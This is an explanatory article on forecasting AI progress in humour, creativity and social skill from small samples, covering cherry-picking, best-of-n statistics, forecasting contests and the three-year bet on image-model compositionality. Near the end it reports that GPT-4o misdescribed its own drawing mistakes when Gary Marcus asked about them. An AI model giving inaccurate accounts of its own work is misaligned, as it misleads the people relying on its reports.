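# Forecasting AI's progress in humour, creativity and social skill from early examples

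## What is being forecast, and what counts as an early example?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Since the first widely seen language and image models appeared, people have judged where the technology is heading from small samples of its work, such as one joke, one picture, a page of fiction, or a surprisingly good or bad conversation. One or a few such outputs become an early example when someone infers from them what a new model or its successors can do. These inferences are especially hard to check for humour, creative work and social skill, because there is no set of correct answers against which to mark a joke or a condolence.

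One failed expectation came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At a Wall Street Journal conference in 2014, when he was president of the startup fund Y Combinator, he granted that a computer doctor would be better with numbers, but said that computers were "nowhere near" being good at cases that called for empathy, judgment or creativity. At the same conference on 17 October 2023, he said that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought". *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) compares the two remarks and counts Altman among the people who misjudged how hard creativity would be for AI.

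The 2014 remark, however, described the machines of 2014, and Jones read it as a belief that only humans could be creative. In the blog post *AI*, from the same year, Altman called it possible, "probable, even", that creativity would emerge from learning, and predicted a natural division of labour between people and machines only if nobody ever worked out how to make computers creative. Altman also used "creativity" there to mean something close to wanting, as when a program decides for itself to care about writing a novel. In 2015, in *Technology predictions* and its companion posts on machine intelligence, Altman saw little progress on creativity in forty years, but still thought it might arise from a few simple algorithms with enough computing power. By 2023 the creativity under discussion was making pictures and bedtime stories on request, which a system can do without wanting anything.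 The two halves of the famous reversal are therefore partly about different kinds of creativity.

In 2022, OpenAI released DALL·E 2, a system that draws pictures from written descriptions. Altman, in *DALL•E 2*, recalled the conventional wisdom of a decade earlier that AI would affect physical work first, then office work, and creative work last, if ever. The order now looked reversed. He contrasted DALL·E 2, which could make a "complete work", with the programming assistant Copilot, which was "very far" from writing a full program, though he expected both to get a lot better. The comparison soon became outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists writing functional software from simple prompts among the things that leading systems now do.

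### How a model produces an output

A language model is a system trained to predict text, which can then write, converse and follow instructions. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, training maximises

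L(t) = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | tⱼ₋ₖ, …, tⱼ₋₁ ; Θ)

where tⱼ is the token at position j, the terms after the bar are the k tokens before it, and Θ stands for the settings. Pretraining yields what engineers call a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, and a request for a joke may well get a list of further requests for jokes.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human feedback, which moves the model towards answers people prefer. It can also come from an automatic score, but only on a checkable task, meaning one whose result a computer can mark right or wrong, such as a proof or a program with tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, post-training and extra computing at the time of use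 have driven a growing share of improvement since January 2025, with the clearest gains in mathematics, coding and science. No comparable automatic mark exists for a joke or a short story, so developers can ask people to rate them or use a model judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. Progress on proofs is therefore weak evidence of progress on jokes. Post-training may also affect homogeneity, the similarity of outputs to one another within one model or across models.

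To generate text, a model first computes the probability of every possible next token, as Huyen (2024) explains. It then draws one token according to those probabilities and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it means that the same prompt can produce different outputs. If the most likely next word has a 60 per cent chance, four in ten runs will use another word. Because each chosen word affects the probabilities of those that follow, a different word early in a joke can lead to a different joke. Users can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero the model should always choose the most probable token, but commercial services still do not return identical answers every time, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

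Image models learn from pictures paired with captions, and the captions explain a good deal about early failures. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, gives examples from the web. A photograph of a bathtub was captioned with the address of a plumbing retailer, and one of a quilt on an ironing board with "is he finished...just about!" Even accurate captions tend to leave out the position, number and colour of objects. A model trained on such captions can learn what a bathtub looks like but learn little about "behind" or "three". Early models therefore had trouble with prompt following, which is how closely a picture respects the words of the request, their order and their meaning. Betker and colleagues trained a second model to write long, accurate captions, which made up 95 per cent of the captions OpenAI used to train DALL·E 3.

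OpenAI has since changed the method twice more. In March 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), it built image generation into a language model so that the system could use everything the model had learned when making pictures. In April 2026, it added a thinking mode that reasons about the request and can search the web before producing an image.

### One output, the model, and the models after it

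Someone who posts a feeble joke from a new model and comments that AI will never be funny has made two leaps. The first is from one joke to how good the model's jokes usually are, though nobody has seen most of them. The second is from this model to models that do not yet exist.

Selection is the easiest way to go wrong when judging a model from its output. Cherry-picking means showing the best or worst of many outputs as if it were typical. Betker and colleagues avoided this by labelling one set of sample pictures as the best of four, but pictures shared online rarely carry such a label. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The few that become famous have been heavily selected, usually by people who wanted to impress or to mock.

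Averages can also differ a lot without a casual viewer noticing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave its image model prompts it had written to provoke forbidden pictures. An automatic grader decided which pictures broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgements. In the ordinary mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures (22.0 per cent) broke them, compared with 6.7 per cent in thinking mode. Someone who drew one picture at random from each mode would see two acceptable pictures, and so no difference, about 73 per cent of the time.

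Early examples also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or extra training used to get a model's best work. Weak elicitation can make a model seem less capable than it is. Betker and colleagues gave DALL·E 3 short requests such as "a bird scaring a scarecrow", then had the language model GPT-4 expand each one into a paragraph describing the scene. With the longer prompts, the same image model often got pictures right that it would otherwise have got wrong. Two people using different prompts could therefore report honestly on the same system and disagree about what it could do.

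Whether a model's failure is a good guide to its successors depends on why it failed. Part of the cause of the distorted pictures from 2022 was bad captions, which developers could replace, though the pictures may also have shown that machines did not grasp how objects relate to one another. Nobody could have identified the caption problem from the pictures alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar example, a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that replied at once proposed a sugar cube and praised the wordplay. A reasoning system, one trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, considered a pencil and a candle before settling on the right answer, a coffee bean. The first answer showed how one kind of system could fail, but it was a poor guide to what the next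 kind would do. Successes can mislead too, because present abilities are what the report calls "jagged", meaning that systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some basic ones.

A near-term forecast looks from a few months to about three years ahead. Large changes can happen in that time. When ChatGPT launched, about three years before the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, and now they do. But the period is short enough that the models people can try today still provide some evidence about what is coming. Altman made his two conference remarks nine years apart, and the earlier one holds up much better as a forecast for 2014 to 2017 than as a forecast for 2023.

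### Humour, creativity and social skill as things people can observe

A forecast of AI humour needs an outcome that outsiders can observe, because arguments about whether a machine "really" has a sense of humour tend not to get resolved. Humour here means the ability to make people laugh, or at least rate a line as funny. The fairest test is a blind comparison, in which raters do not know whether a person or a machine wrote each line.

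Creativity is the ability to produce work that is both new and good. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, published in 1984, is a book of stories, poems and aphorisms by a program called Racter. One passage begins, "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." The sentence was probably new, but *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, calls the book little more than a stunt that a publisher would hardly have touched had a human written it. A smooth imitation of a well-known sonnet has the opposite problem, because it is good but not new.

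Social skill is the ability to understand people or to influence them in conversation. Observers can check whether a model correctly identifies what someone feels, believes or wants, whether the person comes away feeling understood, and whether an opinion or a donation changes afterwards. These checks don't show whether the model feels anything. Jones offered GPT-4's reply to the message "Someone in my family is very sick" as a sign of how far machines had come since 2014. The reply was sympathetic and sensible, but it was a single output, and Jones hedged by calling it as close to compassion as technology can get.

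### The evidence forecasters use

Jones's exchange is a single sample, the easiest kind of evidence to collect. A single sample can prove that a model is able to write a good joke, provided the model didn't copy it, but it can't show how often the model will do so. Some observers therefore give the same prompt to successive models, which keeps the task constant and makes change easy to see. But each answer is still a single sample, and a prompt that becomes famous may end up in the training data, after which a better answer may reflect memory more than skill.

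Test scores over time draw on many more outputs, and they work best where tasks can be checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* plots leading systems' scores from April 2023 to November 2025 on tests of programming, mathematics and scientific reasoning, but not on jokes, stories or conversation. Scores for those have to come from human raters or model judges, whose own preferences affect the results. Tests can also overstate ability. Second Thoughts argues that GPT-4 passed the bar exam while lacking the memory and reliable reasoning that legal practice requires, because the exam is a simplified substitute for the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test results and practical usefulness the "evaluation gap".

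Expert surveys and betting markets address the future directly. A survey pools the judgement of people who know the field, but they have often seen the same striking examples as everyone else, so their errors may run in the same direction. In a betting market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is a rough estimate of its probability. The value of both methods depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast or bet came true. For example, a contract on the first published book of fiction by an AI would have paid out in 1984 because of the program Racter, but the payout would not have shown how well AI could write.

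Second Thoughts lists four criteria for a good milestone: a clear definition, a direct connection to the question of interest, some real effect on the economy or society, and no room for hollow solutions like Racter's. According to the paper, only two of its proposals, excelling at the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house, seemed to meet all four. Another proposal, "Write a good novel", did not, because nobody could say precisely what "good" meant.

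Sales and prizes reflect much besides quality, so they only partly solve that difficulty, even though buyers and juries decide what is good and the result is public. A novel by a machine might sell because a machine wrote it, and Second Thoughts rejects commercial success as a yardstick because a book can succeed for accidental reasons. Second Thoughts would also rule out significant human help, including editing, although most human novelists have an editor. If a person prompted the model and then selected and revised its output, a prize for the book is much better evidence of what the collaboration can produce than of what the model would have written alone.

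## How much can a handful of outputs tell you?

Suppose that a model has a probability p of writing a good joke each time it tries, and that one try does not affect the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one good joke is therefore

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in ten of a model's jokes is good, ten tries have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one good joke, and 25 tries have a 93 per cent chance. Someone who generates 25 jokes and posts only the best one can therefore make a model that is bad at jokes look competent.

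When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, it was unusually open about how it had selected its samples. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the number of tries behind each one. OpenAI reported ten tries for a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, 25 each for a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling, and one for a battle scene with Legolas and Gimli. In a footnote, it admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking", since staff had chosen the samples by hand. OpenAI also estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics, and did worse on technical ones.

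### How far one good output should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an example should change an observer's mind. Imagine that a new model must be one of two kinds. A strong model writes a good joke half the time, and a weak one a tenth of the time. Before seeing any jokes, the observer thinks the two equally likely. If one joke drawn at random turns out to be good, the probability that the model is strong becomes

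(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83

Suppose the observer sees a good joke and knows that it was the best of ten. A strong model would produce at least one good joke in ten attempts 99.9 per cent of the time, and a weak model 65 per cent of the time. The probability that the model is strong is then 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.651), or about 61 per cent. For the best of 25 it is 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent the observer started with.

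The nine discarded jokes are more informative than the one on display. If the observer learned that all nine were bad, the probability of a strong model would fall to about 2.5 per cent, because a model that succeeds half the time rarely fails in nine out of ten attempts. This is why OpenAI's labels were useful. If its staff stopped at the first good unicorn story, GPT-2's success rate on that prompt was probably much closer to a tenth than a half.

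Real outputs are less independent than the formula assumes. Ten jokes from one prompt may be variations on a single joke, and post-training can make a model's outputs more alike, so ten tries may give only as much information as three or four independent ones.

The best of ten outputs is sometimes the right thing to measure. An illustrator can throw nine pictures away, and under the terms of a 2022 bet about picture prompts, one correct image in ten was enough for success on a prompt. But a person who tells a chatbot about a death in the family gets one reply, so the right measure in that case is p.

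### What a run of failures can rule out

A model that produces twenty bad jokes in a row may still write a good one about one time in seven. If p is the probability that any one joke is good, the probability of twenty straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰. This equals 0.05 when p = 0.14, which is therefore the upper limit on p at the 95 per cent confidence level. Someone who drew ten jokes from a model with that success rate would find at least one good one 78 per cent of the time, so a critic who reports twenty bad jokes and an enthusiast who reports one good joke may both be describing the same system honestly. Lowering the upper limit on p to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row.

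Even that calculation assumes that the prompt made the task clear. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model, trained only to continue text. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the people who wrote the training text were often ignorant or careless, so a model that learned to predict them also learned when to make their mistakes. A clumsy prompt could therefore lead to clumsy writing even if the model was able to write better.

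Changing the prompt can make a large difference to the output. arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post on fiction, describes running four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story five times each. The quality varied radically between prompts. A blogger called janus, replying to nostalgebraist, reported a similar effect on a task with a right answer, sorting five whole numbers. GPT-3 succeeded 28 per cent of the time when asked in ordinary English, 50 per cent with ten worked examples in the prompt, and 76 per cent with a prompt that was laid out like documentation for a Python program but contained no examples or extra information about how to sort.

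A single bad prompt can also cause all twenty failures. In the earlier example, twenty independent failures would almost rule out the strong model. But suppose three prompts in ten are so unclear that neither model ever succeeds with them, and the observer used one prompt throughout. Twenty failures then lower the probability of a strong model only from 50 to 44 per cent, because the most likely explanation is a bad prompt. The observer would learn more from five tries with each of four prompts than from twenty tries with one.

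The writer Gwern put the general point in a heading: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Gwern (2020), in *GPT-3*, described repeatedly turning failures that other people had posted into successes by using a better prompt. Exams have the same asymmetry, as nostalgebraist noted. A student who knows the material may fail because of an upset at home, but a student who doesn't know it will almost never get full marks by luck.

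Gwern concluded that the question to ask is whether any prompt works. This is a good rule for deciding what is possible, but it needs a limit.

Another reader of nostalgebraist's essay imagined a prompt that gets GPT-3 to prove a famous theorem because the prompt already contains the proof. In a less extreme case, a person who spends an afternoon rewording a request for a poem puts some of their own taste into the result, so the poem is evidence about both the person and the model.

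### From one model to the next

A handful of outputs from a single model can show, at best, how good that model is now. A forecast requires knowing how fast models are improving. One astonishing story from a new model is no evidence of that unless the observer also knows what the previous model would have written from the same prompt.

Comparing two models gives an estimate of the rate of progress, but the estimate is imprecise when it rests on a few outputs. Suppose an older model writes three good jokes out of ten and its successor writes five out of ten. The apparent gain is 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 points worse to 62 points better. With a thousand jokes from each model and the same success rates, the interval narrows to a gain of about 16 to 24 points.

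Even perfect measurements of two models would not determine how well the third will do. If the first succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, the third would reach 70 per cent if success rises by the same number of points again, 64 per cent if the failure rate shrinks by the same proportion, and 83 per cent if the success rate grows by the same proportion. Progress might also stop at 50 per cent. All four forecasts fit the two measurements exactly.

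Gwern had a longer series, based on how many poems it took to find one worth showing. It took a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and about five, perhaps as few as three, with GPT-3. That is a steep improvement as judged by one consistent reader, and much better evidence than a single poem. But the GPT-3 figure applied only once Gwern had found a good prompt, so some of the improvement came from better prompting.

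There is a further difficulty in moving from what developers can predict to what people notice. Developers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and loss falls smoothly as models grow. A skill may not follow the same curve. janus gave the example of a task that takes 100 steps, where one bad step ruins everything:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
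|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Someone who tested only the whole task would see the model go from hopeless to promising to reliable, even though its error rate at each step fell by the same factor of ten both times. A long detective story is partly like this, because one contradiction about who is dead can spoil the plot. nostalgebraist, who had not considered the argument before, accepted it for some tasks but replied that ordinary writing is more forgiving. An odd word makes a paragraph only slightly worse, so prose can improve gradually.

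Pass-or-fail examples can also make gradual progress look sudden. AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) opens with a question that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 all got wrong and GPT-4 got right. Anyone following that question alone would have seen no progress for three years. nostalgebraist found hidden progress by testing GPT-2 on the order of American presidents. OpenAI researchers had reported that small models put George Washington in every position. When nostalgebraist looked past each model's first guess, the right name was often among its top ten, which showed that the small models had partial knowledge.

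### The argument that larger models would disappoint

nostalgebraist wrote the essay in July 2021, after reading tens of thousands of machine-written samples, many of them from a bot on the blogging site Tumblr. Its target was an argument common among enthusiasts. Developers can keep lowering loss by adding data and computing power. They may be able to continue until almost no predictable pattern in text is left. A model that predicted text that well would need most human abilities, because the text includes textbooks, economic debates and translations. And each affordable increase in size makes models noticeably more intelligent. nostalgebraist accepted everything except the last step.

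The objection rested on the idea that extra capacity goes first to a model's worst weaknesses, because the penalty for a wrong prediction is heaviest where the model is most badly wrong. Models therefore become passable at almost everything while still small, and then improve slowly at all of it. On this view, a larger model mostly removes noise from abilities that a smaller one already has. The Tumblr bot went through four sizes, from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters (the adjustable settings inside a model). At each step nostalgebraist could barely notice a change, but the total change was noticeable.

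In nostalgebraist's account, language models' failures became rarer but no more sensible. One GPT-3 sample began as an accurate encyclopedia entry on a Harry Potter film, but then Dumbledore died and reappeared alive in a hospital wing, and the text ended as a cheerful film review. nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would make this kind of error a little less often, and that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal", automating routine writing but staying weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities.

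The reasoning forecast was wrong. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. But the essay was about making models larger, and those systems were not just larger copies of GPT-3. Developers had also trained them to reason step by step and added ways to check attempts and discard bad ones. nostalgebraist came close to anticipating this in the comments, describing human thought as a babbler that produces arguments and a critic that rejects most of them. nostalgebraist suspected that a language model would work better as part of a similar procedure. nostalgebraist also added corrections before publishing the essay in November 2021, including one to acknowledge that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included two tasks on which ability jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

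nostalgebraist's warnings about reading samples have lasted better. People tend to be amazed by the first model they meet and to credit its size, even when a smaller predecessor could do most of the same things. And a larger model may do better on a prompt partly because it is better at guessing what the person wants, which an observer can easily mistake for greater skill at the task.

### What forecasters expected

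While nostalgebraist was writing, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, was organising a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. In *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) recounts how badly the forecasters did. Two of the contest's tests concerned language models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics contests. The computer science students who tried these problems scored between 40 and 90 per cent.

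The best models then scored 44 per cent on MMLU and about 7 per cent on MATH. The forecasters expected a score of 57 per cent on MMLU by June 2022, and the result was 68. On MATH they expected 13 per cent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the result was 50. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress.

On MATH, both the level and the slope misled people. Accuracy was very low, and the test's creators had found that it rose "very slowly with model size". They warned that substantial progress would need better algorithms if that trend continued. The jump to 50 per cent came from a single paper on a model called Minerva, published one day before the deadline. Minerva had been trained further on a large amount of mathematical text, so the creators were right that size alone would not be enough, but people underestimated how soon someone would try something else.

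The timing also affected the forecasters' score. If the Minerva paper had come out two days later, the published record would still have been about 7 per cent, and a forecast of 13 per cent would have looked slightly too optimistic. But timing doesn't explain the following year's error. The 2021 forecast for June 2023 was 21 per cent, according to AI Digest, and the result was about 70 per cent.

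Forecasts improved once people had seen these surprises. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored a second round of forecasts, made in the summer of 2022. For both of his own forecasts, the result fell near the middle of the range he had given, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again too low on MMLU. Steinhardt suggested that writing down a number, with a small reward for accuracy, makes experts more careful than they are in hallway conversation.

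A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting many kinds of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, including MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad gold medal. The experts averaged 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent. Across all 38 questions settled so far, which also covered subjects such as climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend. That formula would not have predicted the jump on MATH, where the published trend was nearly flat.

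By 2025 the errors were smaller and went in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, with end-of-year scores.

| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
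| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These people already expected fast progress, so their success does not show that experts in general had caught up. They were also much worse at predicting effects outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion.

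A wider panel has also seen progress arrive early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

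Nearly all of these forecasts concern checkable tasks. Surveys by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts came a little closer to creative work. Cotra notes that AI researchers in 2016 expected language skills to arrive later than they did, and skill at games and robotics to arrive sooner. In mid-2022, they still thought AI was years away from writing an essay for a high school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. However, a joke or a short story needs more than the clarity and correctness that can earn a history essay a good mark.

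## What happened to the bet that AI would learn to follow picture prompts?

In mid-2022 Scott Alexander tried to design stained glass windows with DALL·E 2, which he described in *A Guide to Asking Robots to Design Stained Glass Windows* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Traditional subjects often came out well. But when he asked for a woman in a library with a raven holding a key, DALL·E 2 dropped the stained glass style and put a window in the library instead. None of the ravens had a key. Adding a moose to a picture of the astronomer Tycho Brahe made Brahe look a little like Santa Claus. Alexander concluded that DALL·E 2 could not separate style from subject, and that every object in a scene affected all the others.

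DALL·E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. It could draw a red sphere and a blue cube, but it could not match each colour to the right object or put the right object on top. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called compositionality "the wall" in an April 2022 tweet, which is reproduced on the archive page *Gary Marcus*.

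Alexander expected these problems to go away with "a few months of future research", and guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of them. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. Vitor believed the AI failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problems would be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor offered to bet on it.

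In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained why he accepted. He had given a recent version of GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had used to show GPT-2 failing, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He then gave it six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored it four and a half out of six. From this he predicted that a much bigger but otherwise similar DALL·E 3 would arrive in a year or two and solve the problems he had found. He added that none of this proved Marcus wrong, since a slightly improved version of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, would also have fixed particular complaints without coming anywhere near human intelligence.

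Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out a flaw in this test. Alexander had retested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not see whether the newer one had become worse at anything. If two models each answer any question correctly half the time, the newer one will get about half of the older one's failures right and appear to have improved. Marcus reported in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that Davis gave GPT-3 the full set of questions the two of them had used and found a much smaller gain. Marcus still accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

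### The terms

Alexander and Vitor agreed on five scenes:

- Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- Oil painting: a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

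On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the five prompts produced an image that was "correct in every particular". Gwern would settle any disagreement.

These terms were generous to Alexander. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly only one time in ten. By the best-of-n formula, it has a 65.1 per cent chance of producing at least one correct image in ten tries. Its chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is then

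10(0.651)³(0.349)² + 5(0.651)⁴(0.349) + (0.651)⁵ ≈ 0.77

A model that got nine pictures out of ten wrong would have had about a 77 per cent chance of winning the bet. If the terms had allowed only one image per prompt, its chance would have been less than 1 per cent.

### Three years of grading

Alexander marked some of the results himself. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, marked others using its own raters, and Gwern confirmed the final result.

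| Scene | June 2022, DALL·E 2 (Alexander) | Sept 2022, Imagen (Alexander) | Sept 2022, Imagen (raters) | Jan 2024, DALL·E 3 (raters) | Dec 2024, Imagen 3 (Alexander) | June 2025, GPT-4o (Alexander and Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama with bell | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox in lipstick | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
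| Farmer with ball | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **0** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

The two columns for September 2022 describe the same pictures. Google staff had run the prompts on Imagen and Parti, which the public could not yet use, and Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave Parti two out of five, and noted that it had drawn a third scene correctly in its eleventh image, one too late to count. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the humans with robots. He later wrote that the two sides had agreed to this, but in a 2025 reply to Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who was evidently Vitor said they never had.

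Surge AI's ten raters were much stricter. Nine of them accepted the best picture of the cat, but they split five to five on whether a globe near the llama's tail was a bell. None of them thought the robot holding the basketball looked like a farmer, and most of the balls looked orange. When Surge AI asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, nobody mentioned lipstick, a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Alexander knew the prompts, which probably made it easier for him to see a robot with a small hat as a farmer.

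In another test, twenty raters compared pictures by Imagen and DALL·E 2 without knowing which model had made which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL·E 2 on two, including the farmer prompt, which Alexander had counted as a success for Imagen and a failure for DALL·E 2. He withdrew his claim and apologised to Vitor in a notice reproduced on the archive page *Edwin Chen*, named after the head of Surge AI.

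People then began forecasting Chen's verdict. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) attracted 85 forecasters, and its page shows a community forecast of 90 per cent. Alexander mentions 62 per cent from prediction markets. The answer was no. To get it right, forecasters had to predict both how good the pictures would be and how strict Chen would be, and some were furious with him when he announced the result.

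Chen announced the result in January 2024 in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. None of the 50 pictures from Midjourney, a rival system, was fully correct. DALL·E 3 got nine pictures out of ten right for the cat, two for the farmer and none for the other three scenes. Its overall success rate was 22 per cent, well above the one in ten used in the calculation above. A model with that success rate on every prompt would have won more than 99 per cent of the time, but DALL·E 3 lost because nearly all its correct pictures were for the cat prompt.

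Two of the fox pictures came close to matching the prompt. Chen's team showed them to people who write image descriptions for AI training and asked what was in them. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but was floating in front of the astronaut. In the other the astronaut was holding the fox, but one person took the supposed lipstick for a cherry and another for a tongue.

By December 2024, Alexander thought that Google's Imagen 3 had passed three prompts, which would have been enough to win the bet. He tried to get Chen to confirm this but couldn't, so he decided to wait for the deadline.

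Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that on 1 June 2025, the image generator built into OpenAI's language model GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers still objected, including one who would have given four out of five because the lead strips between the panes of stained glass did not always join up.

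This was far stronger evidence than the terms required. A model that is right one time in ten would get five first tries in a row right only once in 100,000 attempts. Alexander came to think the judges had been right to fail the earlier models, which he believed had got some of the scenes right by coincidence.

### Had AI mastered composition?

Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). He wrote that Alexander had won the bet, but that the opening of Alexander's post implied AI had mastered compositionality, which success on five prompts did not show. Alexander had been more careful in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242*, he claimed only that Imagen's pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress could improve composition, and he agreed that Marcus had a point about how sure anyone should be after five examples.

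Marcus's first complaint was that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers might have trained on them, even deliberately. This is a fair criticism of the bet's design, but memorisation probably doesn't explain the result. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o got a prompt right that wasn't part of the bet, a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. One of Alexander's readers got a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy. A reply in the comments, apparently from Alexander, says the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty.

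Marcus's other evidence is harder to rebut. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, from left to right: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. It failed all four times. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misdescribed its mistakes when Marcus asked about them.

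Part of the difficulty is the number of details. A model that gets each detail right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will draw a scene with four details correctly 66 per cent of the time, but a scene with eight only 43 per cent of the time. It would fail the eight-detail prompt four times in a row about 11 per cent of the time, so length could explain Marcus's result, but only with some bad luck.

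The mistakes all made the scene more ordinary than Marcus had asked for. DALL·E 2 had done the same in 2022, when it put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Several of Alexander's readers reported that, whatever time they asked for, ChatGPT drew clocks showing about ten past ten, as clocks in advertisements usually do. GPT-4o could override what was usual in its training pictures much more often than DALL·E 2 could, but not reliably.

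Alexander had also found a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't quite follow. He asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, while a raven on its shoulder held a key. Readers noticed that the raven in the picture was sitting on a shoulder that wasn't properly attached to the fox.

Marcus thinks such failures come from limits inherent in language models, and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander thinks that what people call real understanding is deeper pattern-matching, so humans and AI differ in degree. He compared GPT-4o to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away when a system could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and carry on, though he admitted he couldn't prove this.

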